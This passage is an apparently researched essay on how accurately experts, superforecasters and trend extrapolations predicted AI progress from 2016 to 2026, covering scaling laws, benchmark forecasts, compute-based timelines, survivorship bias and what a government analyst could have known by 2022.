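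Todd's conclusion is too sweeping in places. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on four of five tests, including FrontierMath, and far too low only on a cybersecurity test. Todd also agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet. Superforecasters have since adjusted, and in a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute they expected AI to complete most eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

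### Extrapolating from scale

The most accurate forecasters before 2023 tended to measure progress and extrapolate the trend. Miles Brundage, who spoke at the European Parliament's workshop, had argued for this method in January 2017 using AI's scores on Atari games. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he reported a Brier score of 0.22 and said his forecasts were best when he had numbers to extrapolate and worse when he relied on a few bullish experts or a sense that a field was "hot".

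Language models followed an unusually regular trend. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI showed that a model's error in predicting the next word fell steadily as developers increased its size, the amount of training text and the computing power used to train it. The error was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power, so each tenfold increase in C cut the error by about 11%. The pattern held as C increased more than a millionfold. GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, appeared that May and stayed close to this trend.

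This trend supported a definite forecast that companies that spent more would get better models, and that they had good reason to do so. Forecasters couldn't use it to predict which abilities would appear or when, because an 11% smaller error in predicting words could mean better grammar or the ability to do algebra. Someone who extended the trend in 2020 could have predicted more capable language models with some confidence, but not a score of 50% on MATH in June 2022.

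In July 2022, Steinhardt predicted the MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023 by listing likely sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimating what each would add. Both results fell well inside the predicted ranges, and most of the MMLU gain came from scaling up, as Steinhardt had expected. Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd about level with these forecasts, followed by the 2022 tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The reasoning Steinhardt recorded in advance mostly held up, though two test scores are limited evidence.

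Few AI systems had been tested on MATH by August 2021, so forecasters had little trend to extrapolate. A reader of Steinhardt's first review suggested looking at how scores on other new tests had grown. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the missing last word of a passage, AI scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. A forecaster who checked that history would have considered a large jump on MATH much more likely.

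Scale was a less reliable guide to distant dates. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then projected when someone could afford it. The central estimate was about 2050, which Cotra moved to about 2040 in August 2022. Small changes to the assumptions in such a model can move the date by many years. A retrospective on the forecast at the blog Astral Codex Ten is subtitled "Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project." For example, a system that needs a million times more computing power than today's would arrive in 20 years if the supply doubled every year, but in ten if it quadrupled.

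### Forecasts remembered because they came true

People whose bold forecasts about AI turned out right are now famous, while those who were wrong are easier to forget. With enough bold forecasters, some would have been right by luck.

Some bold forecasts were wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He has since conceded the error, as Bolt (2026) notes in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job*. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), counted one success among five settled predictions, the Olympiad gold. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be among the most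 extreme, so its success rate is weak evidence about careful forecasters.

A fairer test uses forecasts collected before the results were known and then scored in full, as in the AI Impacts surveys, Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament. No group did well on mathematics in the contest or the tournament, which supports the objection, since no large group of outsiders foresaw everything. But specialists gave the actual AI results higher probabilities than superforecasters did on all four questions, and nobody picked those questions afterwards to make the specialists look good.

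Forecasters can also be judged by whether they do well a second time. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026, in which companies built ever larger models and people took up chatbots. It is probably the most admired forecast of its kind, and so the one most likely to be dismissed as lucky. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and others published a second scenario, *AI 2027*, with many checkable figures. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The forecasters were grading their own work, and by either estimate the scenario was too fast. Todd, who scored the field separately, still considered *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. Luck alone probably does not explain both results, but a government that planned around either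 scenario would have needed to allow for delays.

### What an analyst could have read by 2022

A government analyst without access to secret information could have found most of this material before ChatGPT. The 2016 survey's forecasts of when AI would write essays and code had been public since 2017. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) summarised expert surveys going back to 1972. OpenAI's results on scale and GPT-3 were public from 2020, as were drafts of Cotra's estimate. Steinhardt's account of how wrong forecasters had been about progress on the MATH benchmark appeared in July 2022, and the 2022 AI Impacts survey followed in August. The forecasts from the 2022 tournament were not yet public.

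The median researcher in the 2016 survey gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. The National Intelligence Council did not estimate the probability of such a catastrophe in 2021. The survey question had no deadline, and researchers have no special skill at predicting extinction, so the 5% figure is only a summary of professional opinion.

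In September 2022, an analyst could have used these sources to tell a minister that researchers had expected AI to write very good school essays by about 2023 and good code by about 2026, that larger models kept improving predictably, and that AI's progress in mathematics had just badly surprised forecasters. The analyst could also have given around 2060 as the estimated date for machines that outperform people at everything, with a one in ten chance by 2029. The sources offered no forecast of how fast a chatbot would spread or whether governments would hold a summit about the risks, because none of the surveys or contests included questions on either.

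The analyst could also have tried GPT-3. OpenAI dropped its waiting list in November 2021, and from then on anyone in a supported country could open an account and ask the model for an essay.
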